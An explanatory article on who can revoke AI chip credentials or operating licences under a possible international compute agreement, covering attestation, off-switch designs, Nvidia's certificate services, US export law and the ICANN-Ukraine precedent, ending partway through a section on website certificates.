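# Who may revoke AI chip credentials under an international compute agreement

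## What is an AI chip credential, and when does revoking it stop the chip?

An AI chip is a processor designed to train and run AI models. Recent AI chips can carry a credential, which consists of a secret key inside the chip and a certificate in which the issuer, usually the company that designed the chip, vouches for that key. The chip can use its credential to sign a report of its identity and the software it runs, and someone can then check that report remotely. Revoking a credential means issuing a signed declaration that nobody should accept it any longer.

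Few people care who may revoke a chip's credentials while its owner and vendor are on good terms. People would care under an international compute agreement, because a state that used its chips' reports to prove compliance would depend on whoever could revoke the credentials behind those reports. In some designs, the same authority could also switch the chips off. Revoking credentials and switching off chips work quite differently, though people often confuse the two.

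### What a compute agreement would be, and how things stand

In an international compute agreement, states would make promises about their use of AI chips and accept some way of checking those promises. The agreement would focus on chips because each one is a physical object in one place and very few companies make them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). According to an estimate cited in that paper, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

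In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest that states could promise to cap the computing power behind any one model, or to start a large new training run only with the approval of several states. Their proposal, FlexHEG for short, would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a security processor that monitors what goes in and out. The hard part is proving that a state has not carried out a hidden training run, and for this they propose compute accounting. Every chip signs receipts for its work, and the state shows that the receipts add up to everything its data centres could have computed, which leaves no capacity unaccounted for.

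Other researchers would build the limit into the hardware. In October 2026 more than two dozen of them proposed a ten-year pause on training new models, during which factories would make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are useless in practice for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the group, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could also accept only approved models. Somebody would have to approve those models, so this design could still require a signing key and a decision about who holds it.

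No such agreement exists between the United States and China, the two states that matter most. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI, and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments commit to talk and to warn. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly, according to Reuters' sources in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord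 ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That accord covers theft, smuggling and the protection of infrastructure, and China is not a party to it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This falls far short of a compute agreement, whose main purpose is monitoring.

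The United States and China still disagree about chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that two Chinese ministries objected. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation among the topics. As of early December 2026, the two governments have announced no agreement that limits AI chips or settles who may revoke their credentials.

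### Keys, signatures and certificates

Credentials rest on public-key cryptography. A computer generates two long numbers together, a secret key and a public key. The owner guards the secret key and can hand the public key to anyone, because nobody knows a practical way to work back from the public key to the secret one. (Large quantum computers might change that for the algorithms in common use.)

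To sign a message, the holder feeds the message and the secret key into a formula that produces a short string of digits, the signature. Anyone else can then feed the message, the signature and the public key into a second formula, which returns yes or no:

- signature = Sign(secret key, message)
- Verify(public key, message, signature) = yes or no

A signature passes a check against a public key only if it was made with the matching secret key and nobody has altered the message since, even by one character.

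A valid signature shows only that someone with the secret key signed the message. It doesn't show who that person is or whether the message is true. A certificate identifies the signer by stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular chip. It is a short document signed by someone its reader already trusts.

The relying party (whoever checks the chip's report and decides whether to believe it) checks the signature on the certificate with the signer's public key. That key may come with its own certificate, signed with a higher-level key, and so on up to the root key. The relying party has stored the root key's public half in advance and takes it on trust. In a typical chain for an AI chip, the root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which might cover one product line, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip. Because the root key doesn't sign each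 chip's certificate, the vendor can keep its secret half in a vault and rarely take it out.

Whoever holds the root's private key can certify a chip that does not exist. If they give an ordinary laptop a new key pair and a certificate under that root, the laptop's reports will look exactly like those of a genuine AI chip. A relying party therefore has to trust the holder both to keep the key safe and to certify only genuine chips.

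### One chip, from the factory to revocation

At the factory, a machine writes a unique secret into an AI chip, or the chip generates its own key pair from physical noise. Ideally, the secret key never leaves the chip. The vendor records the matching public key and signs a certificate for it, which gives the chip its credential.

Some months later it sits in a data centre, and inspectors from another state want to know what it is running. They are the relying party, and the exchange goes like this:

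1. The inspectors send the chip a nonce, a random number that they will use only once.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded (firmware is the low-level code that controls the hardware). The fingerprint is a short number that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the code.
3. The chip signs the nonce and the fingerprint with its secret key and returns them along with its certificates.
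4. The inspectors check every certificate up to the root, then the signature on the report, then that the nonce is theirs and that the fingerprint belongs to software they accept.
5. They check that nobody has revoked any of the certificates.

This is called attestation. The nonce stops the owner from replaying an old report, recorded when the chip was running something harmless.

Suppose someone with a good laboratory extracts the secret key from chip 4417. Any computer with the key can then produce reports in the chip's name. When the vendor learns of the theft, it can add the certificate's serial number to a revocation list, which it signs and publishes. Or it can run an online status check, where the relying party asks a server about the certificate and gets back a signed answer, either "good" or "revoked". (Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already runs an attestation service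 for its own products.) Either way, step 5 fails and the inspectors reject the report.

Chip 4417 itself keeps computing, because nobody has sent it anything. The list went to relying parties, and only their behaviour has changed.

Revoking credentials can still harm a state even if its chips keep running. Under compute accounting, suppose a state runs 10,000 chips of equal capacity and someone revokes the credentials of 500 of them. Even if those 500 only forecast the weather, the state can no longer prove it, so 5% of its capacity is unaccounted for and the other side cannot tell whether the state is hiding something. Revocation can also stop particular work. If the owner of an AI model releases its decryption key only to chips that pass attestation, a chip with a revoked credential cannot load that model, though it can run anything else.

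The damage also depends on which certificate in the chain is revoked. Revoking a single chip's certificate discredits only that chip, while revoking the intermediate certificate discredits every chip below it, possibly a whole product line. Nothing above the root can revoke it in the ordinary way, so each relying party has to remove it from its own store of trusted keys.

### Four powers that people confuse

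The same company could hold all of the powers in this table, which is one reason why people mix them up.

| Power | What its holder signs | Effect on a chip that is already running | If the holder signs nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing credentials | A certificate for a chip's public key | None | Existing credentials remain good; new chips get none |
| Revoking credentials | An entry on a revocation list, or an online status answer | None; relying parties reject the chip's reports | The chip stays trusted |
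| Granting operating licences | A permission that runs out | The chip works until the permission is used up | The chip stops or slows |
| Signing firmware | The low-level code that the chip will accept | None until the owner installs it; after that, whatever the new code does | Nothing on an ordinary chip; if firmware expires, the chip stops or drops to restricted use |

If an authority decides on day 0 to revoke chip 4417's credential, the effect on the chip depends on the mechanism. With a revocation list, relying parties reject the chip's reports as soon as they fetch the new list, but the chip can keep computing indefinitely. If the chip needs a seven-day licence and received its latest one three days earlier, it runs until day 4 and then halts. If its firmware expires every three months and the owner updated it a month earlier, the chip can run for about two more months.

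Suppose instead that a fire in the authority's server room stops it from signing anything. With a revocation list, every credential keeps the status it had on the last list, so any that thieves have copied since then still work. With licences, chip 4417 still halts on day 4, because nothing inside it can distinguish a political decision from a fire or a cut cable.

So when no update arrives, the chip stays trusted under the revocation system but is disabled under the other. Revocation lists usually carry a date by which the next one is due, and a strict relying party can reject every report once that date has passed, or whenever the status server fails to answer. That party then stops trusting the chips, but they keep running.

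An off command does not work, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block the command. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is refusing to renew a time-limited licence. If each licence lasts L days and the owner renews on the last day, a refusal takes effect within 0 to L days, or about L/2 on average. L is also the longest outage that any chip could survive. A shorter licence therefore lets the authority stop a cheating owner's chips sooner, but it also makes a failure of the authority's network more likely to stop everyone else's.

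Firmware has the widest effect of the four. Chips with secure boot check at start-up that the vendor has signed the firmware. Many also have rollback protection, a counter that only increases and blocks any firmware version numbered below it. The owner of an ordinary chip can decline a new version and keep using the chip. FlexHEG would remove that option by having the security processor block any chip that doesn't receive regular firmware updates, every three months in the designers' example.

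The rules in the firmware could also expire, at which point the chip would either stop or fall back to a baseline ruleset. The baseline would permit a limited set of uses whatever the authority does, such as running clusters too small to be dangerous or jobs that an authority has permanently signed as safe. The designers compare it to a bill of rights, but concede that nobody could reliably force owners to update it, so a loophole in it might never close. The signer of rule updates could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

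Two other mechanisms resemble revocation but are distinct from it. A FlexHEG enclosure that detects tampering wipes the chip's secret key, which also ends attestation, and could optionally destroy the chip. The designers keep the tamper-response circuit separate from the security processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If a location rule lets a chip run only after exchanging signals with a trusted landmark nearby, however, whoever operates the landmark can shut the chip down by not answering, even without a revocation key or a licence key.

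### An off-switch in the circuit

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, applies the licence idea at the circuit level. His design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls one simple but necessary function, such as a switch that routes data left or right, and keeps its own usage allowance, a count of how much work it may still do.

When the power comes on, the allowance is 0 and the block does no useful work. It generates a 128-bit random number and sends it out, probably by way of the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid for that number only. The block checks the signature against a public key and, if it is good, adds a set amount to the allowance. Every operation subtracts one. At 0 the block stops again and waits:

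- at power-on: allowance = 0
- on a valid licence: allowance = allowance + the licensed amount
- on each operation: allowance = allowance − 1
- the block works only while the allowance is above 0

The random number does the same job here as in attestation: it makes last week's licence worthless. Could a new number match an old one by luck? Petrie puts the chance at about 10⁻²⁵, on the assumption of 36 trillion earlier licences. (The inputs he lists multiply to 3.65 trillion, which only makes a match less likely.)

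Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness in a security system, but here he would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Defeating one gains him nothing, because the rest still corrupt the calculation. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a clandestine project with a billion dollars to spend, and treats a state that openly attacks chips in its own possession as the harder case.

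The factory builds the public key into the chip's circuitry, and nobody can change it afterwards. Petrie chose this design to prevent accidental or deliberate misconfiguration. It also means the chip holds no secret that a laboratory could extract. For an international agreement, though, the design has a drawback that he does not discuss. The authoriser has to be chosen before the chip goes into production, and that choice lasts as long as the chip does. A later treaty could move the power to another body only by transferring the matching secret key, and nobody could ever be sure that the old holder had kept no copy.

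A thief who copies the secret key that signs licences can issue unlimited licences and so keep chips running without permission. If every copy of the key is destroyed, all the chips that depend on it run out their licences and stop for good. To guard against theft, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together and giving different batches of chips different keys. To guard against loss, he suggests keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. In case the network fails, he would make licences last days and have an emergency way to deliver them, by satellite or, as a last resort, by someone carrying a storage device. None of these measures helps if a holder with the key and a working network declines to sign, which is how revocation works in a licence system.

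Petrie describes a design and reports no prototype. He expects that new hardware would take years to make and longer to replace the chips already in use. Each round of random numbers also requires sending about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which operators of data centres cut off from the internet may not like. He leaves the question of who authorises outside the scope of the paper, but mentions two candidates, domestic regulators and the countries in an international agreement.

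### Earlier proposals for operating licences

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. CNAS compared the licence to the product keys that unlock commercial software and said the manufacturer or a regulator would renew it. The immediate purpose was export control. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence expired. Enforcing future international agreements was a later application. CNAS estimated that leading firms could harden the necessary hardware in 18 months to four years.

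*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a quicker but weaker method, a firmware update that could reach chips already sold, perhaps within a year. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a serial number and a quantity of clock cycles. The chip accepts the licence if the identity number matches, the serial number is higher than any it has used, and the regulator's signature is valid. It then counts down the cycles and halts at zero. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under eight days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second.

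Licences in this version are not tied to a fresh random number, so an owner could collect them in periods of low use and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposed that the regulator require attestation that the chip had used its old licences before granting new ones. A chip whose credential had been revoked could not provide that attestation. Under this rule it would receive no new licences, so revocation would stop it a few days later.

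The 2024 paper leaves open who should grant licences, but says it should "probably not" be the chip manufacturers, who might be reluctant to refuse a customer because of the bad publicity. Manufacturers could still deliver the licences from their existing servers. But in the firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer could therefore release an update containing a different public key, and the regulator would lose its power to license every chip that installed it, even if nobody had touched the regulator's secret key.

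## Who can revoke AI chip credentials today?

Today, the company that designs an AI chip is the one that can revoke its credentials. The best-documented case is Nvidia, which holds the root key, certifies its chips and runs the service that relying parties use to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The US government doesn't appear to hold any of these keys, but Nvidia has to obey its laws.

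### Nvidia's root key

Nvidia runs its own certificate system, NVIDIA Device Identity Services. Nvidia (2026) describes the full four-level chain of keys for its switch trays, the units that carry data between machines in a data centre. The top level is a common root key, which a company service called ORCA stores and manages. Next is an intermediate key that Nvidia keeps at its headquarters, followed by the keys of the factories that certify the devices, and finally the device's own key, which signs its reports.

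Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) with a chain of five certificates. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, Nvidia's remote attestation service returns an error for any chain that doesn't belong to its own system. Nvidia also doesn't support anyone else's attestation certificates for the separate security chips that protect some of its hardware. A government that wanted to certify those security chips itself would first have to persuade Nvidia to change the product.

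### The status service

In the last step of attestation, the relying party checks with Nvidia for revocations. Nvidia opened its online status service for the H100 GPU in July 2023 and added the switches that link GPUs in August 2024, according to its *Releases*. The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the protocol generally, "unknown" means that the server can't determine the status, perhaps because it doesn't recognise the issuer, according to Nexus, which sells certificate software.

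The sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, lists the next update as due exactly one day later. If a chip's owner saves a "good" answer at noon and Nvidia revokes the certificate at one o'clock, the owner could keep showing the saved answer until noon the next day. Inspectors can prevent this by querying the server themselves with a fresh nonce.

Inspectors need Nvidia's cooperation to check a chip's status. Nvidia announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services would require an access key, which users get by opening an account with the company. Users without a commercial licence may use the services only to develop a product, not to sell one. Nvidia could therefore shut out inspectors by closing their account. They would then be unable to confirm the status of any chip, even if Nvidia had not revoked any credentials.

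A relying party that checks the reports on its own computer still depends on Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a method in which the relying party does the comparison locally but gets the expected values and the certificate statuses from Nvidia. For sites that have no internet connection or must keep their data in one country, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which stores copies of both on site. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. A state with its own Trust Outpost could keep checking reports during a short network failure, but it would still be relying on copies of Nvidia's decisions.

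### Revoked software and certificates on hold

Nvidia can also make a chip fail verification without revoking the chip's own certificate. It publishes signed reference files that list the expected fingerprints for each version of its firmware and its drivers (the software a computer uses to control the GPU). If Nvidia revokes the certificate behind one of these files, every chip running that version fails a strict check until its owner installs a different version. The owner doesn't have to replace the chip, but a single revocation could affect a whole fleet on the same day.

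In the general protocol, a "revoked" answer can mean a permanent revocation or a temporary one, called a hold, which the issuer can lift. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* shows that the results its software gives to a relying party include the reason for a revocation and a warning if that reason is "CERT_HOLD". Relying parties can also set the software to continue despite a hold. Nvidia describes this setting only for the certificates behind the reference files, and its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* likewise lists hold status for those files. It is unclear whether Nvidia would ever put a single GPU's own certificate on hold.

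With this setting, the relying party decides how much a hold matters. Under a compute agreement, two inspectorates could reach opposite conclusions about a state's compliance from the same hold, unless the agreement specified how to treat it.

### Does a revoked chip still compute?

A GPU almost certainly still works after Nvidia revokes a certificate in its chain. The troubleshooting guide doesn't say so outright, but it recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement, which would be pointless advice if the chip had already stopped working.

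Nvidia has also documented GPUs that kept running normally after failing attestation. One repair for Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, permanently turns off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements the chip reports. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 didn't recognise the change, so attestation failed. Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability. They were caused by mismatched measurements rather than revocation, but they show that a Hopper GPU doesn't shut down just because a relying party rejects its report.

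Confidential computing comes closest to an exception. This mode protects a customer's data even from whoever operates the data centre, and a GPU running in it accepts no work until someone marks it "Ready". Nvidia leaves that step to the user or to the software that manages the machines. If their policy is to reject revoked chips, the GPU stays idle. An owner who doesn't care about attestation can presumably mark it Ready anyway, or run it outside this mode, where the step doesn't exist.

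AMD and Intel also keep revocation in-house. Each has its own root key for its server processors with attestation features, and each publishes its own revocation lists. Intel sells a checking service, Trust Authority, which can verify Nvidia's GPUs. Customers can have it check the GPU's evidence locally, but Intel still relies on Nvidia for the reference files and certificate statuses, so Nvidia keeps the power to revoke even when another company does the checking.

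### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data such as temperature, energy use and faults from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool supports Hopper chips and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the later two, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

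Nvidia can estimate a chip's location from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, as TRT World reported before the feature's release. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or a busy network.

Use of the tool was voluntary at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia made it a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that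 the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* explains that the tool is meant to verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls. The data centre's operator also sees the results. How much Nvidia sees is less clear. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that the company can see if its chips turn up in regions where they shouldn't be, while Tom's Hardware reports that it doesn't automatically receive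 location data from every customer. None of these reports mentions access for the host state's government.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence can't disable GPUs, and Jacobs reports that it only monitors them and can't change how they behave. Nvidia has also said that its GPUs have no remote shut-off mechanism, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Customers can test the claim about the monitoring program because they can read its code and run it on their own servers. Those tests don't cover other ways to disable a chip, such as new firmware, which Nvidia also signs. If a neocloud removed the program, its existing GPUs would presumably keep running, and Nvidia's leverage would be its ability to withhold the next delivery.

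### How the US government can act through Nvidia

Export-control law is the most direct route. It gives the Commerce Department broad authority to allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, as The Standard explains. For example, the remote-access restrictions of November 2026 require a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Commerce announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. By the 30th, Nvidia was saying it would apply the rule worldwide. Washington therefore changed the terms for data centres in other countries within two weeks, through a company whose chips they want.

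Sanctions could reach further, because they cover services as well as goods. When the US Treasury puts a foreign company on its main blocking list, American companies generally may not deal with it, and some have cut off foreign customers for this reason. If a listed company ran a data centre in a state that had joined the compute agreement, Nvidia's lawyers would have to decide whether Nvidia could keep answering status queries about that data centre's GPUs. If Nvidia stopped, strict relying parties would reject those chips' reports once the last "good" answer expired, perhaps within a day, even though nobody had revoked the chips' credentials.

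A court might also order Nvidia to revoke a certificate. In 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone by writing and signing special software. Apple fought the order, and the FBI got into the phone another way before a higher court could rule, so the case didn't settle how far such orders can go. Revoking a certificate would take Nvidia much less work than the order demanded of Apple, because Nvidia already has a service for it.

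The US government is not publicly known to have made Nvidia revoke a GPU's credential by any of these routes. The remote-access rule shows that Nvidia will change its dealings with foreign customers when the law requires it, but it does not show whether the government would extend such requirements to credentials.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced chips from reaching China through other countries. The main duties in the bill are these:

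- The Commerce Department must require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent their diversion to countries of concern, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.
- Chipmakers must notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, as The Standard reports.
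- The Commerce Department must study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

None of these duties requires anyone to switch off a chip. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the bill as introduced requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and Eastland reports that the text changed very little in the final negotiations. The Commerce Department's study might later recommend something stronger, but that would be a separate decision.

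The location checks could still give revocation a new consequence. In the method Transformer describes, a server times the chip's reply, which has to prove the chip's identity. A chip with a revoked credential would therefore fail the check and might look smuggled to the US government.

The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Anonymous sources told Eastland that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final text. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Act as introduced allowed 180 days for implementation.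 If the final text keeps that period and the president signs it in December, the location requirement would begin around June 2027.

### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to TRT World, the regulator asked whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. In Transformer's view, the American tracking bill had added to China's concerns.

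Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and that adding them would be a bad idea because hackers and hostile governments could use them too. Transformer points out that timing a chip's replies requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. In Transformer's view, Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same problem because both make foreign customers trust its products less, which threatens its sales.

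Even if everything in Nvidia's reply is true, it wouldn't resolve the concerns of a state under a compute agreement, because Nvidia can revoke its GPUs' certificates openly, without any hidden access to the chips. China could take an H20 apart, find no kill switch, and still depend on an American company to confirm that the chip's reports were genuine.

### Should the vendor keep the power to revoke?

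The vendor has knowledge that an outside body would struggle to match. With the repaired Hopper GPUs, for example, Nvidia knew about the repair and could tell customers which driver versions caused the failed reports. An international inspectorate that saw only those reports might have suspected tampering and revoked genuine chips.

The vendor can also act faster. Nvidia already has a status service, and it can sign a revocation without asking other governments to vote. With answers valid for one day, any relying party that kept up to date would learn of a revocation within a day of its signing. But investigating a suspected theft and deciding what to do could take much longer, and a company might be slow to confirm that its product had failed.

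Nvidia's reputation gives it good reason not to revoke the credentials of a foreign customer's chips over politics, because other customers would notice and might look for another supplier. Its record on tracking suggests that this restraint is real but weak. In 2025 Nvidia avoided endorsing the Chip Security Act, and industry groups wrote to Congress calling the act's tracking requirements burdensome. By the end of November 2026, with Congress demanding tighter controls, Nvidia was requiring foreign companies to use its own tracking tool. Reputation may also restrain Nvidia least in China, where the restraint would matter most. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

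Commercial motives can also lead a vendor to revoke too little. If thieves copied an intermediate key, the proper response might be to revoke the credentials of a whole product line, and many customers would then ask the vendor for replacements. Petrie's worry that manufacturers would hesitate to refuse a customer an operating licence applies here too. Nvidia already uses preferred access to its chips to get cloud companies to accept monitoring, and it could use favourable treatment over credentials in the same way.

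The bigger problem is that Nvidia would have no obligations to the other states in the agreement. A treaty binds the governments that sign it, and Nvidia's obligations are to its customers under contract and to the United States under law. If China believed that Nvidia had unfairly revoked the credentials of China's chips, it could complain to the company or to the US government, which might have ordered the revocation.

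Vendor control might be good enough for an agreement among close allies, but it isn't for one between rivals, because the vendor's advantages don't require it to make the final decision. Nvidia could investigate flaws, warn the other parties within hours and recommend which certificates to revoke, while someone else decided.

Vendor control would cause a different problem for chips designed in China. If Huawei held the root key and the revocation power for the chips in Chinese data centres, American inspectors would be relying on a company that has to obey the government they were inspecting. Beijing could order Huawei to leave a stolen credential in force or to certify chips that didn't exist, though it would have no reason to cut off its own chips.

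## Could revocation be used to disable a rival's computing power?

Revocation could disable a rival's computing power if the chips need operating licences to run. If the chips carry only credentials, revoking them can stop the rival from proving what its chips are doing, but the chips keep working.

There is no public record of anyone doing either to a state's AI chips. The closest cases involve internet addresses, website certificates, office software and AI models. In those cases, organisations that could cut off access generally did so when a government with legal power over them wanted it. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, refused a government that had no such power over it. Where the holder of a revocation power is based and does business therefore seems to matter more than its good intentions.

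### Losing computation and losing proof

If a rival revokes the credentials of a state's chips, the state can no longer account for their capacity. The harm depends on the agreement. If unaccounted capacity counts as a breach, the rival can put the state in breach by signing a revocation list, then cite that breach as grounds for sanctions or for leaving the agreement. If the state may invite inspectors to examine the chips in person, it can undo part of the harm.

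Revoking a rival's chip credentials also hurts the state that does it. That state could no longer rely on the chips' reports, which were its best view into the rival's data centres. If it honestly feared a secret training run, it would be making one harder to detect.

With licences, the victim also loses the computation. Suppose it has 100,000 chips running continuously on seven-day licences, with renewal dates spread evenly through the week. If the holder stops signing, about 14,300 chips stop each day, and none are running after a week. If licences last L days, the share of chips stopped after t days is t/L, up to a maximum of 1.

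Revoking credentials has the same effect if chips must attest before they get new licences, as in Petrie's 2024 proposal.

### Four forms of abuse

The most obvious abuse is for a state on the brink of war to publicly revoke the credentials of its rival's chips or stop renewing their licences. If the chips need licences to keep running, this could give the revoking state a large military and economic advantage within days; otherwise it amounts to little more than a public accusation. The victim would find out the same day, from the announcement or from failed status checks. It could protest, bring in inspectors and retaliate against any chips whose keys it controls. It may also be able to ration its remaining licences. In Petrie's off-switch design, licences count operations rather than days, so the victim could save the allowances of less important chips by leaving them idle, provided it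 never cut their power.

A state that holds the revocation power can disable a rival's chips with less blame by falsely claiming that someone has stolen a key. Revocation is meant for stolen keys, so other states can dispute only the evidence of theft. The rival will notice the revocation at once but may never learn whether the theft was real. It can't prove that nobody copied a key, and the holder can say that publishing its evidence would help the thieves. The rival can ask for new credentials, but the holder may control those too.

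One way to check whether a revocation is honest is to see whether it affected other customers too. An honest holder would revoke a stolen intermediate key for everyone whose chips depend on it. This check fails if one country bought nearly all the chips under the key, as China may have done if the H20 has its own intermediate certificate.

Selective delay is harder to recognise. A holder can renew a rival's licences a little late each time and blame maintenance. If the owner requests each L-day licence when the last one runs out, and the new one takes d days to arrive, the chip is idle for d out of every L + d days:

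- share of computing time lost = d / (L + d)

With seven-day licences, a six-hour delay in issuing each one reduces computing time by 3.4%, and a one-day delay reduces it by 12.5%. Operators notice the idle chips immediately, but they need other countries' records to tell whether their own licences are being issued unusually slowly. They can protect themselves by requesting licences early, if the rules allow it.

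A deliberate flaw could do similar damage while looking accidental. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider having each of two rival blocs build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips. They advise against having each bloc build the other's security processors, because a bloc could hide flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict its rival's chips.

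Finally, the holder can threaten to do any of these things. During a trade negotiation, for example, it could mention privately that renewals might become difficult, and it might win a concession without signing or refusing anything. The victim would know at once, but nobody else would, and no revocation list would contain any evidence. The victim could publicise the threat, though this would reveal its own weakness, or reduce its dependence over several years by buying other chips. A threat only to revoke credentials is weaker, because the victim knows that its chips would keep running.

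### Ukraine's request to ICANN

ICANN is a non-profit organisation in California. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister asked it to act against Russia's part of the internet. Fedorov (2022) requested three measures:

- revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily;
- help to revoke the SSL certificates for those domains, which let a browser confirm that a website is genuine;
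- shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg, which help computers to look up domain names.

He added that he would separately ask RIPE NCC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members.

On 2 March 2022, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disconnect Russian domains. Its chief executive, Marby (2022), replied that its policies did not allow it to do so on its own, and that acting on such requests would permanently damage trust in the system. ICANN also had no power to revoke SSL certificates. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off* quotes Marby as saying that ICANN has no authority to impose sanctions. RIPE NCC also refused Ukraine, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

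Some in Ukraine's own internet community agreed with the refusal. Domain Incite reports that the founder of Ukraine's domain registry signed an open letter with a former ICANN chair and others, arguing that revoking a country's domain mostly harms civilians and is easy to get around.

ICANN's refusal shows that a technical body can turn down a political request during a war. ICANN could cite written policies, and a treaty could give a revocation body similar ones. But Ukraine, which made the request, had no legal power over ICANN. The United States does, and there is no sign that it ordered ICANN to act, so the case doesn't show how ICANN would respond to a US order.

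### Russian websites lose their certificates

The companies that issue website certificates, known as certificate authorities, acted differently in the same weeks. On 3 March 2022, Certum, a Polish authority, stopped issuing new certificates for Russian and Belarusian companies and for .ru and .by domains. DigiCert, an American authority, paused issuing new and replacement certificates linked to either country. In a release note two weeks later, DigiCert (2022) cited sanctions and export controls.

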